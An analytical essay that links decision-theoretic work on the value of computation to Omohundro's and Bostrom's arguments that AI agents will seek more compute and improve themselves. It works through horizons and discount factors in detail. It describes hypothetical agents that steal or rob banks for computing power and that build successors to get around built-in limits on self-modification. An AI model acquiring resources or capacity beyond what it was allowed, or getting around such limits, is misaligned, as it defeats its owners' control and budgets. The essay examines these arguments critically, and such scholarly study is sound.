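# From Valuing Computation to Acquiring Compute and Self-Improvement

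## What it means to value a computation

The value of a computation is the expected improvement in a decision from doing the computation first, minus the value lost by spending time and other resources on it. Researchers in decision analysis and artificial intelligence use this notion to work out how long a chess program, a medical adviser or a robot should think before it acts. Some writers on advanced AI argue that, because thinking can be worthwhile, an agent that thinks before it acts will also want more hardware to think with, better algorithms and eventually a better mind, largely regardless of its goals. The theory of valuing computation is the natural starting point for that argument, but it supports only a small part of it.

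### From information to computation

Suppose an agent must choose between two actions. It knows that the first succeeds half the time. It knows nothing about the second action's success rate, so it treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Before choosing, it can simulate the second action as often as it likes. Each simulation succeeds or fails at the action's true rate, and uses electricity, money or time. The agent must decide whether to simulate at all and, if so, when to stop.

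Part of the answer comes from Ronald Howard, a decision analyst who asked in 1966 what an agent should pay to learn an uncertain fact before choosing. The value of information is the expected payoff of choosing after learning the fact, averaged over everything the fact might turn out to be, minus the expected payoff of the best choice available now. It is never below zero, since the agent can ignore what it learns, and it is zero when nothing the agent might learn would change its choice.

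The value of a computation can depend on the results of earlier ones, as an example from Conitzer and Sandholm's *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* shows. A robot prospecting for metals may dig at one site or at none, and not digging is worth 1. Gold at site A would be worth 5, but the chance of finding it is one in eight. Silver at site B would be worth 3 and copper at site C would be worth 2, each with an even chance. The robot has time for two tests. An optimal plan is to test for silver first. If the robot finds silver, testing for copper is worthless because copper is worth less than silver, so it should test for gold. If there is no silver, the copper test is worth doing. Conitzer and Sandholm point out that the tests could also be steps of computation.

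Valuing a computation means valuing results the agent works out for itself, rather than facts it gathers. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) describes this as a shift from external to internal pieces of information. The shift is slightly odd because the result of a calculation already follows from the information the agent has, so an agent that could compute without effort would learn nothing from it. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) illustrates this with a combination lock. In the usual analysis, learning the first 20 digits of the combination seems to have no value. Once the effort of computation is counted, the digits have value because they save the agent the work of searching for them.

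Matheson and the statistician I. J. Good independently made the extension in 1968. *The Economic Value of Analysis and Computation* (Matheson, 1968) starts from a "primary" decision, such as how much to bid for a contract, and compares several ways of analysing it beforehand, including Monte Carlo simulation (repeated random trials), to find the most economic one. Good proposed the same idea for chess, to decide which lines of play a program should examine.

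*I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011) quotes Good's 1952 remark that "less good methods may therefore sometimes be preferred" because of the computation that better ones require. Good called the resulting standard type II rationality. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* quotes his 1971 definition: "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards. Type I rationality, the textbook ideal, ignores the time and computation spent deliberating. A type II agent may knowingly settle for a worse chess move because finding the better one would have taken too long.

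Computation takes time as well as electricity, and the delay can be harmful. In *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989) imagined a program advising on a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. If her lungs are failing, she needs a ventilator at once, and every moment of further calculation raises the risk of cardiac arrest. If they are not, an unnecessary ventilator may keep her in hospital for a long time and expose her to pneumonia. More computation improves the program's estimate of whether her lungs are failing, but it could delay treatment she urgently needs.

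### The metalevel decision problem

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, put all this into a form that one can solve. They separate the object-level problem, which action to take in the world, from the metalevel problem, which computations to do before taking it. The metalevel problem then becomes a sequence of choices in its own right:

- A state is the list of results the agent has obtained so far. At the start the list is empty.
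- In each state the agent either runs one more computation or stops.
- Running a computation costs a fixed amount c and adds its result to the list. The agent's current beliefs supply the probability of each possible result.
- Stopping ends the problem. The agent takes the action that then looks best and receives, in expectation, that action's estimated utility.

A policy is a rule for what to do in every state. Write N for the number of computations the agent ends up running, which depends on how the results fall, and μᵢ for the estimated utility of action i at the moment of stopping. The value of a policy is then

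V = E[ maxᵢ μᵢ − c·N ]

where E stands for the expected value. In words, it is what the agent expects from the action it finally chooses, minus c times the number of computations it expects to run. The best policy makes this as large as possible, and it stops in any state where no available computation has positive value.

The formula measures how much a computation improves decisions, not how much information it provides. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) constructs problems in which an agent that always picks the most informative computation gains an arbitrarily small fraction of the available value. Finding out which of two nearly equal actions is better may resolve much uncertainty but barely improve the outcome.

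### Worked examples

In the example with two actions, suppose a success is worth 1 and each simulation subtracts 0.02 from the total. If the agent acts at once, it expects 0.5 from either action. Now suppose it simulates the second action once. With probability 1/2 the simulation succeeds, and the agent's estimate of that action's success rate rises to 2/3. Otherwise the estimate falls to 1/3, and the agent takes the first action, which is still worth 1/2. Before subtracting the 0.02, the agent's expected value is ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 1/2 = 7/12, or about 0.583. This is 0.083 more than acting at once, so the simulation's value is about 0.083 − 0.02 = 0.063, and the agent should run it. A second simulation would not be worth running, whichever way the first came out. The best policy is therefore to simulate once and then act, for an expected total of about 0.563.

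If the deduction per simulation, c, rises to 0.10, the same simulation has a value of −0.017, so the agent should act immediately. Running more simulations would not help. Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy in this set-up never runs more than 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, which is negative when c = 0.10.

The simulation was worth running at a cost of 0.02, but it would not be if the first action succeeded 80 percent of the time. One simulated success would raise the estimate for the second action only to 2/3, which is below 0.8, so the agent would take the first action whatever the result. The improvement would be zero and the value −0.02. More simulations could in principle change the agent's choice, but even perfect knowledge of the second action's success rate would add just 0.02 on average, which is the cost of a single simulation.

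An agent that treats every computation as its last will often stop too early. Suppose the first action succeeds 70 percent of the time and each simulation of the second action costs 0.005. One simulated success gives an estimate of 2/3 for the second action, which is not enough to switch, but two in a row give 3/4, which is. A single simulation looks like a waste when judged alone, yet the plan "simulate, and if it succeeds simulate again" gains 0.0167 on average for an expected cost of 0.0075. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) therefore defines the value of a computation on the assumption that the agent continues in the best way afterwards, and subtracts the cost of any later computations as well. The paper's running example is an emergency manager deciding which cities to evacuate before a tornado. One simulation of the storm may leave too much doubt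 to call off an evacuation, but two or more could settle the question.

But looking further ahead also takes computation. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that choosing the best computations is NP-hard even in very simple cases, so no known method solves every such problem quickly as the number of options grows. An agent that tried to plan its thinking perfectly could easily use more computation on planning than the plan would save. Practical systems use approximations, so the "value" a real agent attaches to a computation is an estimate.

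### Four things an agent might value

The agent with the 0.02 simulations values *this computation*, the one run that improves its decision by 0.083. The phrase "values computation" could describe this, but it could also mean at least three other things.

Valuing computation could mean that the agent values *a general reduction in c*, which would apply to every simulation it ever runs. The obvious way to get this is more compute, meaning hardware and running time, owned or rented. It could mean that the agent values *a better algorithm*, such as a simulator that needs a tenth of the steps for each run on the same hardware. Or it could mean that the agent values *a better mind*, meaning a lasting improvement in its ability to reason, predict or plan. An agent with a better mind might think of a third action that was never on its list, which it could not have found by simulating the second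 action any number of times.

In every state of the metalevel decision problem, the agent can only run one of the remaining computations or stop. The problem specifies the cost c, the set of computations, the list of actions, and the beliefs that turn results into estimates. The formula shows that the agent would do better in a problem with a lower c, but the agent has no option that lowers c. The theory is about how to use a fixed capacity, meaning the hardware and algorithms that determine how well the agent can think per unit of time.

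Tuisov explicitly limits the framework to computations that matter only through the final decision and the resources they use. This excludes any step that changes the outside world, which would include buying a processor. Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning*, similarly describe the aim of the approach as the best performance *given* the agent's powers of deliberation.

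Russell and Subramanian read Good's type II rationality as a standard for the deliberation behind one decision. They find this too narrow because an agent's deliberations come from a program that will face many situations. Under their alternative, bounded optimality, an agent is optimal if its program does best on a given machine. This standard takes better algorithms into account, but the machine is fixed. They also assign the search over programs to the designers, so nothing in the definition makes the agent itself want a better program.

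Nothing prevents a theorist from adding such an option to the menu. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, study a learner that predicts a series of labels using a simple family of rules and can pay a one-off price, c_E, to start using a richer family. Let H be the number of predictions still to come and p the probability that the richer family is needed. Let Δ be what the learner loses per prediction by staying with the simple rules when it needs the richer ones, and δ what it loses per prediction by switching when it does not. Switching now, as against never, is then worth

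H × [ pΔ − (1 − p)δ ] − c_E

The learner bears the burden of switching once but benefits at every later prediction, so evidence that justifies switching early in a long series may not justify it near the end. In the earlier examples, the value of a single simulation depended on one decision and not on any such H, since the agent could gain nothing more from the simulation after acting.

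## The argument that thinking agents will seek more compute and better minds

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro extends this reasoning, that using resources once can bring repeated benefits, to everything that determines how well an AI system thinks. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to study how they work, improve themselves and acquire resources, even if their goals look harmless. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published a related argument with more qualifications in 2012. Both expect agents to seek more compute and to pursue self-improvement, which means bringing about a better mind in themselves or in a successor.

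### Omohundro's drives

Omohundro begins with a system that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. Once such a system is powerful enough, those actions include changing its own software or hardware. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 conference presentation, Omohundro says that a system that makes its algorithms more efficient or learns faster will have "better performance forever". For example, a chess program that finds a better way to search for moves benefits in every later game, not just the current one.

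*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) uses the standard example of a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. The robot would try to get more computing power to run its algorithms, and money for chess books and tutors. Nothing in its goal counts against stealing, so it might break into computers and rob banks. It would also look for more efficient search algorithms, the sooner the better, because it has to discover and install them only once and can use them from then on. Ultimately, it would try to redesign itself completely.

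The robot's interest in thinking better involves more than one drive. Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, puts optimizing algorithms under a drive towards efficiency, inventing new ones under a drive towards creativity, and acquiring resources under a separate drive. An agent could have a strong reason to do one of these and little reason to do another. For example, a program that can edit its own code but has no money may find a better algorithm much easier to get than a better processor.

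A system also has to be careful when changing itself, because a change that subtly alters its goals may make it act against its present goals for the rest of its existence. Omohundro therefore expects it to study itself in detail before changing anything. Suppose a rewrite has a 0.9 probability of working, which would gain an agent 10 units of utility, and a 0.1 probability of corrupting its goals, which would lose it 100. The expected utility of rewriting without checking is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so the agent should leave itself alone, for a gain of 0. If it could first find out for certain whether the rewrite is safe, it would go ahead only if it was, and its expected utility would be 0.9 × 10 = 9. The value of the information it gets from studying itself is therefore up to 9 units.

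Omohundro defines drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". By this definition, a system could lack a drive if its designer gave it other goals that outweigh it. But Omohundro doubts that simple barriers would work, because a system that would benefit from modifying itself will look for ways around them. Even a system with a built-in revulsion against changing its own code might build another agent to do the new computations.

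An agent with a drive to acquire compute would still weigh it against other uses of its resources. Omohundro's resource balance principle is that a system should divide its resources so that a little more put into any one use would contribute equally to its goals. If paying for an hour with a chess tutor would win the robot more games than spending the same money on processors, it should hire the tutor.

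### Bostrom's narrower claim

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes final goals, which an agent has for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues as a means to something else. Some instrumental goals are convergent, meaning they help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that "many intelligent agents" are therefore likely to pursue them. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that an agent might struggle to resist. Filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people today, but people don't usually call it a drive.

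Bostrom puts better minds under cognitive enhancement, more efficient algorithms under "technological perfection" (the search for better ways of turning inputs into outputs), and more compute under resource acquisition. He expects agents to want cognitive enhancement because improvements in rationality and intelligence tend to improve decisions. A superintelligence could use more compute to think faster or for longer, or to run simulated lives and civilizations, so some agents might want compute for reasons that have little to do with making better decisions.

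Bostrom expects cognitive enhancement to emerge as an instrumental goal "for many types of intelligent agent", but not for all, and lists reasons why an agent might not want it. An agent whose probabilities are inconsistent can fall for a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss. But an agent that never bets has little reason to spend effort removing the inconsistencies. An agent with expert advisers may have little need for intelligence of its own, and greater intelligence may require too much time, effort or storage. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims around until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

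Bostrom describes a special case in which a rational agent would place a "very high" instrumental value on cognitive enhancement. The agent's final goals must be "fairly unbounded", so that more resources can keep advancing them, and the agent must be in a position to become the first superintelligence, which might let it shape the future of Earth-originating life as it prefers. Bostrom says his conclusion holds "at least in this special case", so he leaves open whether other agents would value enhancement as highly, but he gives no argument that they would.

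Summaries of the thesis often make it sound stronger than it is. AISafety.info's *What is instrumental convergence?*, a short introduction that cites Bostrom, lists cognitive enhancement among the goals of an AI that makes paperclips and mentions none of his exceptions. John Danaher's 2014 summary for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, changes "many" agents to "all agents", though it later discusses several exceptions. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* describes the idea roughly as the claim that a wide variety of agents will find power conducive to their goals "and hence will pursue power". Bostrom is partly responsible for the stronger reading, because he introduces his thesis with a sentence about "almost any intelligent agent".

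Showing that something would help an agent doesn't show that the agent will pursue it, because the agent may have better options. *Instrumental convergence*, an article from around 2016 on the reference site Arbital, gives the example of a traveller who could get to San Francisco with a $20,000 plane ticket. A $400 ticket would also get the traveller there and leave more money for everything else. Similarly, an agent may have a real reason to enhance its mind but never do it, because another option uses fewer resources and serves its goals better.

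### The premises

Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom gives a full list of what must be true for an agent that values computation to go on to seek more compute, better algorithms or a better mind. The argument seems to need seven premises:

1. More thinking would still improve the agent's decisions.
2. The agent can represent its own capacity, and can change it.
3. Enough decisions lie ahead for the change to pay off.
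4. The gains do not run out.
5. The price is below the gain, and the agent has no better alternative.
6. The improved agent, or its successor, still serves the original goals.
7. Nothing else the agent values rules out the means.

The agent must also act on its reasons, but Omohundro and Bostrom both include this in what they mean by an intelligent agent. Omohundro describes a system that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, and Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning.

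Both state that better thinking or more resources will usually improve an agent's results. This is plausible in general but can be false for a particular agent. If all its decisions are like the earlier choice in which the known action succeeds 80 percent of the time, a faster processor can't improve any of them by more than 0.02.

Omohundro and Bostrom say less about how long the agent has to benefit. A program that makes one decision and then shuts down gains nothing extra from "better performance forever". Omohundro compares a one-time use of resources with benefits over a system's lifetime, but assumes that the lifetime is long. When Bostrom discusses self-preservation, he specifies a final goal that "extends some way into the future". He does not repeat this condition for cognitive enhancement, though he mentions in a note that an agent that heavily discounts the future may decline to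 develop a technology.

Omohundro also assumes that further improvements keep helping. His robot aims to win as many games as possible, so it can always benefit from another improvement. A robot that had to win only one game against a weak opponent might already have all the capacity it needs. Bostrom states this condition explicitly in his special case, though he also argues that an agent that wants only 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources if it had to give up nothing to do so.

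Bostrom discusses the drawbacks of acquiring technology and resources more thoroughly than Omohundro does. He counts the effort of obtaining a new technology, learning to use it and fitting it in with what the agent already has. His conclusions about resources also depend on whether the agent has rivals and how easily it can expand. Omohundro recognises drawbacks too, saying that a system will remove its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive", but he does not examine when that condition holds. An agent's best option could even be to give way to another agent. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes two AIs with the same goals, where the less capable one may decide to destroy itself so that the stronger one can take control.

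Omohundro says explicitly that an agent will want its improved self to keep its present goals, and his advice to study first and modify later depends on this. Bostrom lists preserving final goals as a convergent instrumental goal, but his discussion of cognitive enhancement does not weigh the two against each other, although they can conflict. Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that most AIs able to improve themselves would have very good reasons not to, because the improved AI would threaten the original.

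The premise that nothing else rules out the means is implicit in Omohundro's definition of a drive, since a competing value is one way to counteract a tendency. His chess robot has no such values, so it ends up robbing banks. Bostrom allows for agents whose final goals include not knowing certain facts or not using a particular technology. A more ordinary example would be an assistant that wants to finish its work within the computing budget its owner has set.

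How much each premise matters depends on whether the agent is seeking compute or a better mind. Renting a second processor does not normally change the agent's goals, so preserving them is hardly a concern, and the agent only needs to know that it does better on more hardware. Redesigning its own mind puts its goals at risk and requires a detailed understanding of how that mind works. The argument may therefore succeed for compute but fail for self-improvement in the same agent.

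### Agents that do not represent their own hardware

An agent can be very good at deciding how long to think without knowing anything about what it thinks with. The agent in the earlier example incurs a penalty of 0.02 for each simulation and does best to run one and then act. If it could switch on an idle processor without penalty, and doing so halved the penalty for each simulation, it would gain at least 0.01 on every decision.

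The agent has no reason to switch on the processor. The 0.02 is a fixed number in its program, and none of its beliefs connect that number to a processor. Even if "switch on the processor" is on its list of actions, the agent expects no benefit from it. So the agent misses an improvement that would require no sacrifice, even though it has perfect control over its own deliberation.

A slightly better agent might measure how long its simulations take instead of relying on a fixed number. If somebody else switched on the processor, this agent would notice that its simulations ran faster and could run more of them. A chess program does something similar when it searches more deeply on a faster machine. But to seek faster simulations, rather than just adjust to them, the agent has to represent their speed as something its own actions can change. Arbital similarly argues that an agent does not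 automatically see acquiring computing power as useful, but has to understand that it is a program that tends to achieve more of its goals when it runs on more resources.

Responsible Intelligent Systems, a research project at Utrecht University, makes a similar point against Omohundro in its post *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018). It argues that a chess program's goals mean nothing outside the space of moves it searches, so the program cannot seek more computing power. This is true of ordinary chess programs, which choose only among chess moves, but it is a weaker objection to the robot Omohundro describes, which can evidently reason about money, computers and banks. Omohundro does invite the objection by saying that his argument applies whether a system uses neural networks, theorem provers or any other architecture, but he limits it to sufficiently powerful systems.

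He responds to the worry about self-knowledge by arguing that a system that wants to redesign itself needs a precise model of its current design, and so has a reason to build one. In *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, Omohundro (2013) adds that as systems gain computational resources, they progress from responding to stimuli to learning, deliberation, meta-reasoning (reasoning about their own reasoning), and then self-improvement. Weaker systems may be unable to act on their motivations at first, but Omohundro expects them to gather resources and improve until they can.

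This explains how an agent with a rough model of itself might come to have a detailed one, but not how an agent with no such model would start. The agent beside the idle processor does not know that there is anything to redesign, so it has no wish to redesign itself and no motive to study its design. It places no value on information about its hardware, because it does not expect anything it might learn to change what it does. The progression of architectures does not explain how such an agent would start either. Omohundro defines the systems in it as the best approximations to full rationality that their resources allow, so it indicates what a good designer would build at each level, and an agent at the meta-reasoning stage need not want to reach the next one.

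In practice the gap may be easy to cross. An agent that learns about the world in general will probably learn about computers, and may discover that it runs on one without setting out to study itself. Omohundro's reply then applies, because even a vague belief that more hardware would help gives the agent a reason to investigate. The agent still needs some way to act on what it finds. If it can only make chess moves, understanding its processor perfectly will not get it a faster one, but an agent with internet access and a budget has many more options.

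Arbital also describes how an agent could come to seek compute without understanding why it is useful. Suppose programmers give a system more computing power, and it begins to achieve its goals better. If training then reinforces the behaviour connected with that change, the system may repeat it. The system could then seek compute because doing so worked before, much as an animal can learn to press a lever without knowing how the lever delivers food.

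## What faster thinking is worth over one decision and over many

An agent that knows it could get a faster processor still has to work out whether the faster one is worth having. It can't do this within the metalevel decision problem, where the penalty for each computation is fixed. It needs a larger problem in which it chooses its capacity as well as its computations. The value of a faster processor then depends heavily on the agent's horizon, meaning how many future decisions it cares about and expects to make.

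### The value of a machine

Most of the notation here comes from Russell and Subramanian, who write V(l, M, E) for the value of running program l on machine M in environment E, which is the utility of everything that happens as a result. A bounded-optimal program for M is one with the highest V. For example, a personal computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of programs, so at least one must be the best at tournament chess, although nobody knows which.

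They also write kM for a machine like M but k times faster, and use it to define a looser standard, under which a program counts as good if it could match the best program for M when run on a fast enough machine. The same notation can also put a value on speed. If V(M) is the value of the best program for M, then upgrading to a machine k times faster is worth V(kM) − V(M), before subtracting its price. This difference is never negative, because a program on the faster machine can always idle to match M's speed.

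Running a program on kM, a machine k times as fast as M, is different from letting it run k times longer on M. Russell and Subramanian explain in a note that their programs control their own running time and trade it against the quality of the answer. M could match the effect of kM only if the whole environment slowed down by a factor of k. A faster machine therefore loses less utility to delay with each computation. If a second of delay lowers utility by 10 and the machine does k computations a second, each computation lowers utility by 10/k.

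Another of their notes explains why the earlier examples, with one decision each, could ignore this. Choosing the best computations for a decision coincides with bounded optimality only if the designer builds the agent for a single decision in a single situation. A processor that isn't worth its price for one decision could be well worth buying if the agent will use it for a thousand more.

### From cheaper computations to the value of capacity

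In Hay and colleagues' formula, each computation reduces the agent's utility by c, and the agent expects to run E[N] computations. If c falls by a small amount x and the agent keeps its policy, it runs as many computations as before and loses x less on each, so its expected utility rises by x·E[N].

It may gain more by switching to a policy that computes more. Call that policy's expected number of computations E[N′]. The agent could have used the same policy at the old cost, and would have done no better with it than with the old one. So the whole gain cannot exceed x·E[N′]. For a small enough x the two policies are usually the same or nearly so, and the limits meet:

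gain per decision ≈ x · E[N]

A small fall in the cost of each computation is worth that fall times the expected number of computations. This links valuing computations to valuing capacity. An agent gains more from this fall if it runs many computations per decision.

Hay and colleagues also prove that E[N] is at most the value of perfect information divided by c, even in problems where an unlucky agent might compute for an arbitrarily long time. A 1 percent fall in c is therefore worth at most about 1 percent of what the agent would gain from knowing everything relevant to the decision.

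### A worked example

Russell and Subramanian illustrate their theory with a simulated mail sorter, which must read each letter's postcode and send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. They assume that a neural network that runs for time t reads the code correctly with probability 1 − e^(−λt), where λ only sets the time scale. Each extra unit of running time therefore improves accuracy less than the one before.

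The same curve can describe an agent that faces a series of similar problems. Suppose that success is worth 100 and that w units of work succeed with probability 1 − e^(−w). Each second costs 10, the machine does k units of work a second, and the agent finds out whether its answer is right only by acting on it. If it does w units of work, it expects

100(1 − e^(−w)) − 10w/k

It should keep working until the next bit of work adds only as much as it costs, which happens when 100e^(−w) = 10/k, or w = ln(10k). Putting this back into the formula gives the value of a decision on a machine of speed k:

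V(k) = 100 − (10/k)(1 + ln 10k)

The agent loses nothing by fixing w in advance. Russell and Subramanian prove that when time has a constant cost, the best program is a single procedure, the one whose quality minus time cost is highest. (They add that no cost of time is really constant for ever, but it is a useful approximation for short delays.)

| Speed k | Seconds of thought | Chance of success | Cost of time | V(k) | Gain from the last doubling |
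|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 90% | 23.0 | 67.0 | |
| 2 | 1.50 | 95% | 15.0 | 80.0 | 13.0 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 97.5% | 9.2 | 88.3 | 8.3 |
| 8 | 0.55 | 98.8% | 5.5 | 93.3 | 5.0 |
| 16 | 0.32 | 99.4% | 3.2 | 96.2 | 2.9 |

Of the 13.0 that the first doubling adds, 5 comes from better answers and about 8 from saved time. The agent gets the full 13.0 only if it adjusts how long it thinks. If it kept doing 2.30 units of work per problem, the doubling would add 11.5. If it kept thinking for 2.30 seconds, the doubling would add 9.0.

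The rule about small falls in cost fits these numbers reasonably well, even though a doubling is not small. The first doubling cuts the cost of a unit of work from 10 to 5. The agent does 2.30 units before and 3.00 after, so the gain is between 5 × 2.30 = 11.5 and 5 × 3.00 = 15.0.

Speed would be worth less to an agent that could recognise a right answer as soon as it found one. Such an agent would stop at that point, after one unit of work on average, so V(k) would be 100 − 10/k and the first doubling of speed would add only 5. Many mathematical and programming problems are closer to this case, because their answers are easy to check.

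The value of speed also depends on the kind of time pressure. With no deadline and no penalty for waiting, extra speed would add nothing, since the slow machine would eventually do as well as the fast one. If there is no penalty for waiting until a deadline exactly one second away, the first doubling adds 23.3, but the third adds only 1.8, because by then the agent almost always finishes in time. If the deadline instead comes at random, after one second on average, the first doubling adds 16.7 and the third still adds 8.9, because some deadlines arrive before the agent has finished, however fast the machine is.

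The gains need not shrink smoothly, or at all. Conitzer and Sandholm describe a newspaper company that has until 5 a.m. to plan delivery routes in three cities. Five hours of computation can save it at most 2.5 units, but a sixth hour would raise this to 4, because one city's problem needs six uninterrupted hours to show its full benefit. A machine 20 percent faster would fit six hours' work in before the deadline and so increase the savings by 60 percent. They note that algorithms often have a set-up phase that produces no improvement, and that some start improving again when they switch to a different kind of search. An agent that estimated the value of a faster machine from its last few minutes of progress could therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate it.

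### How many decisions repay the price

Suppose each doubling of speed costs 200, in the same units as success and delay. The first doubling isn't worth buying for a single decision, since it adds 13.0. Even an infinitely fast machine would add only 33.0.

Over many decisions the gains add up. The mail sorter works in what Russell and Subramanian call an episodic environment, in which the utilities of separate episodes add together and no episode affects the next. If the agent's problems are like this, a doubling is worth H times its gain per decision, minus its price of 200, where H is the number of decisions still to come. The first doubling repays its price after 16 decisions, the second after 25, the third after 41 and the fourth after 69. Higher stakes would shorten these periods, and rising hardware prices would lengthen them.

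An agent may also care less about later decisions than about the present one. The discount factor is the weight, between 0 and 1, that it gives each decision relative to the one before. With a factor of 0.95, the weights on an endless series of decisions are 1, 0.95, 0.95² and so on, which add up to 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. The first doubling is then worth 20 × 13.0 ≈ 261, so the agent should buy it, but not the second, which is worth only 165. With a factor of 0.9, the weights add up to 10, and the agent should buy no doublings. With a factor of 0.99, they add up to 100, and it should buy four.

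The discount factor applies per decision, not per year, so a factor of 0.9 is more impatient than it looks. An agent that makes a thousand decisions a day and gives each year 5 percent less weight than the one before has a discount factor of about 0.99999986. Its future counts for as much as seven million undiscounted decisions. At a constant price of 200, even the tenth doubling would repay its price within three days. For an AI system that handles a constant stream of small problems, the horizon premise may be easy to satisfy even if the system is fairly impatient or will run for only a few months. The premise is much harder to satisfy for a system that runs for a single task and has no stake in what happens afterwards.

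Other things reduce the value of future gains in much the same way as impatience. Take the agent with a discount factor of 0.99, which would otherwise buy four doublings:

- If there is a 2 percent chance after each decision that its owner replaces it, the effective factor is 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.970, and it should buy two.
- If the gain from new hardware shrinks by 1 percent with every decision, because parts wear out, the factor is 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.980, and it should buy three.
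- If it pays now but the hardware arrives five decisions late, it loses about 5 percent of the gain, and it should still buy four.

To combine them, write g for the gain per decision, γ for the discount factor, q for the chance of replacement, u for wear and d for the delay. A doubling is then worth

g × [γ(1 − q)]^d / [1 − γ(1 − q)(1 − u)]

With all three at once, the first doubling is worth 284 and the second only 180, so the agent should buy just one.

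Replacement counts as a loss here because the hardware then stops serving the agent's goals. If a successor with the same goals took over the machine, the gains would continue and q would drop out of the formula. Hardware wears out more obviously than algorithms do, which is one reason to find Omohundro's phrase "better performance forever" more plausible for software. But algorithms can also become obsolete. Russell and Subramanian expect that a learning agent whose program is too small for its environment will have to plan over a shorter horizon and keep rewriting itself.

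### Bostrom on discounted costs

In a note to his discussion of resource acquisition, Bostrom considers an agent that discounts the future exponentially and is spreading through space. The speed of light limits how quickly its resources can grow, so the present value of resources gained in the distant future shrinks towards zero. Bostrom argues that expanding at that time could still be worthwhile, because the present value of the resources used to expand shrinks too. If the agent sends out another self-replicating probe in 100 million years, the same discount factor applies to the resources the probe uses and to those it acquires, "modulo a constant factor".

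The worked example supports him on this point. With a discount factor of 0.95, buying the first doubling now is worth 261 − 200 = 61. Buying it 50 decisions from now is worth only 4.7 today, because discounting reduces both the gain and the price to 7.7 percent of their size. The agent has less reason to care about the later opportunity now, but it should still buy the doubling when the time comes.

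However, the constant factor can determine whether the agent should ever buy anything. The agent pays first and benefits afterwards, and the discounting between the two does not cancel. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first doubling is worth 130 and costs 200. Delaying the purchase by 50 decisions shrinks the loss from 70 to 0.4 but does not eliminate it. So Bostrom's note gives an agent a reason to keep expanding only if the agent already finds expansion worthwhile. His remark that heavy discounting can rule out developing a technology suggests that he accepts this.

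The cancellation also depends on each purchase being like the last. Bostrom's agent can launch each new probe with resources it acquired shortly before, so the wait between spending resources and benefiting need not grow. If the wait did grow, expansion would eventually stop. The agent with a factor of 0.95 should buy the first doubling if it arrives within five decisions of payment, but not if it takes six.

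A known end date makes an even bigger difference. An agent that will make exactly 100 decisions and weights them equally should buy four doublings at the start. If its first chance to buy a faster machine comes when it has 15 decisions left, it should refuse, even though the price and the gain per decision are the same. Bostrom's argument works for an agent whose future always looks equally long. That roughly describes a civilization spreading through space, but not a program with a fixed task.

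### Valuing thought without valuing speed, and the reverse

On the slowest machine in the example, an agent that acts without thinking expects 0, and one that thinks for 2.30 seconds expects 67.0. But if this is the agent's last decision, new hardware that arrives tomorrow is worth nothing to it. An agent can therefore value computation highly and have no reason to want more compute.

Conversely, an agent can have a reason to want a faster machine even though it places no value on using the one it has. Suppose success is worth 8 instead of 100. On a machine with k = 1, thought initially adds value at a rate of 8 a second, but the time it takes subtracts 10 a second, so the agent should act at once. On a machine with k = 2, thought initially adds 16 a second, so the agent should think for about a quarter of a second, which raises its expected net value from 0 to 0.65.

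This is consistent with the rule that a small fall in cost is worth the fall times the expected number of computations. The agent initially runs no computations, so a small fall is worth nothing, and the machine must become more than 25 percent faster before the extra speed has any value. The gain per doubling of speed rises and then falls, with the first doubling adding 0.65 per decision, the second 1.94 and the third 1.84.

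Suppose this agent has 200 decisions ahead and each doubling still costs 200. One doubling would earn only 130, but two would earn 518 and cost 400. The best plan is to buy four, which earn 1,156 and cost 800. An agent that considered one doubling at a time would never buy any. The agent in the earlier example made the same mistake when it judged each simulation as if it were the last.

So whether an agent values computation now is poor evidence about whether it should seek more compute. Better evidence is how much thinking it would do on the faster machine, how much that thinking would improve its decisions, and how many such decisions it has left.

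### Thinking ahead on the same machine

An agent can also use the time between problems to prepare for ones it may face later. Horvitz (2001), in *Principles and applications of continual computation*, studied how a system should spend this idle time. If the aim is to reduce the expected delay, the best policy is to work on the most likely problem until it is solved, then on the next most likely, however long each takes. Each second of preparation shortens the delay by a second if that problem comes up, so on average it saves one second times the problem's probability.

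Horvitz also covers problems like the one in the worked example, where thinking has diminishing returns and each second of delay loses the same amount of value. A second of preparation is worth the probability of the problem times that loss, until the agent has done as much work as it would have done anyway. After that, it is worth the probability times how much the extra thought improves the answer.

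Suppose the agent with k = 1 knows what its next problem will be and has 2.30 idle seconds before it arrives. It can do all its thinking in advance and act as soon as the problem arrives, which raises its expected value from 67.0 to 90. This gain of 23.0 exceeds the 13.0 that the first doubling would add, and the agent gets it without buying anything.

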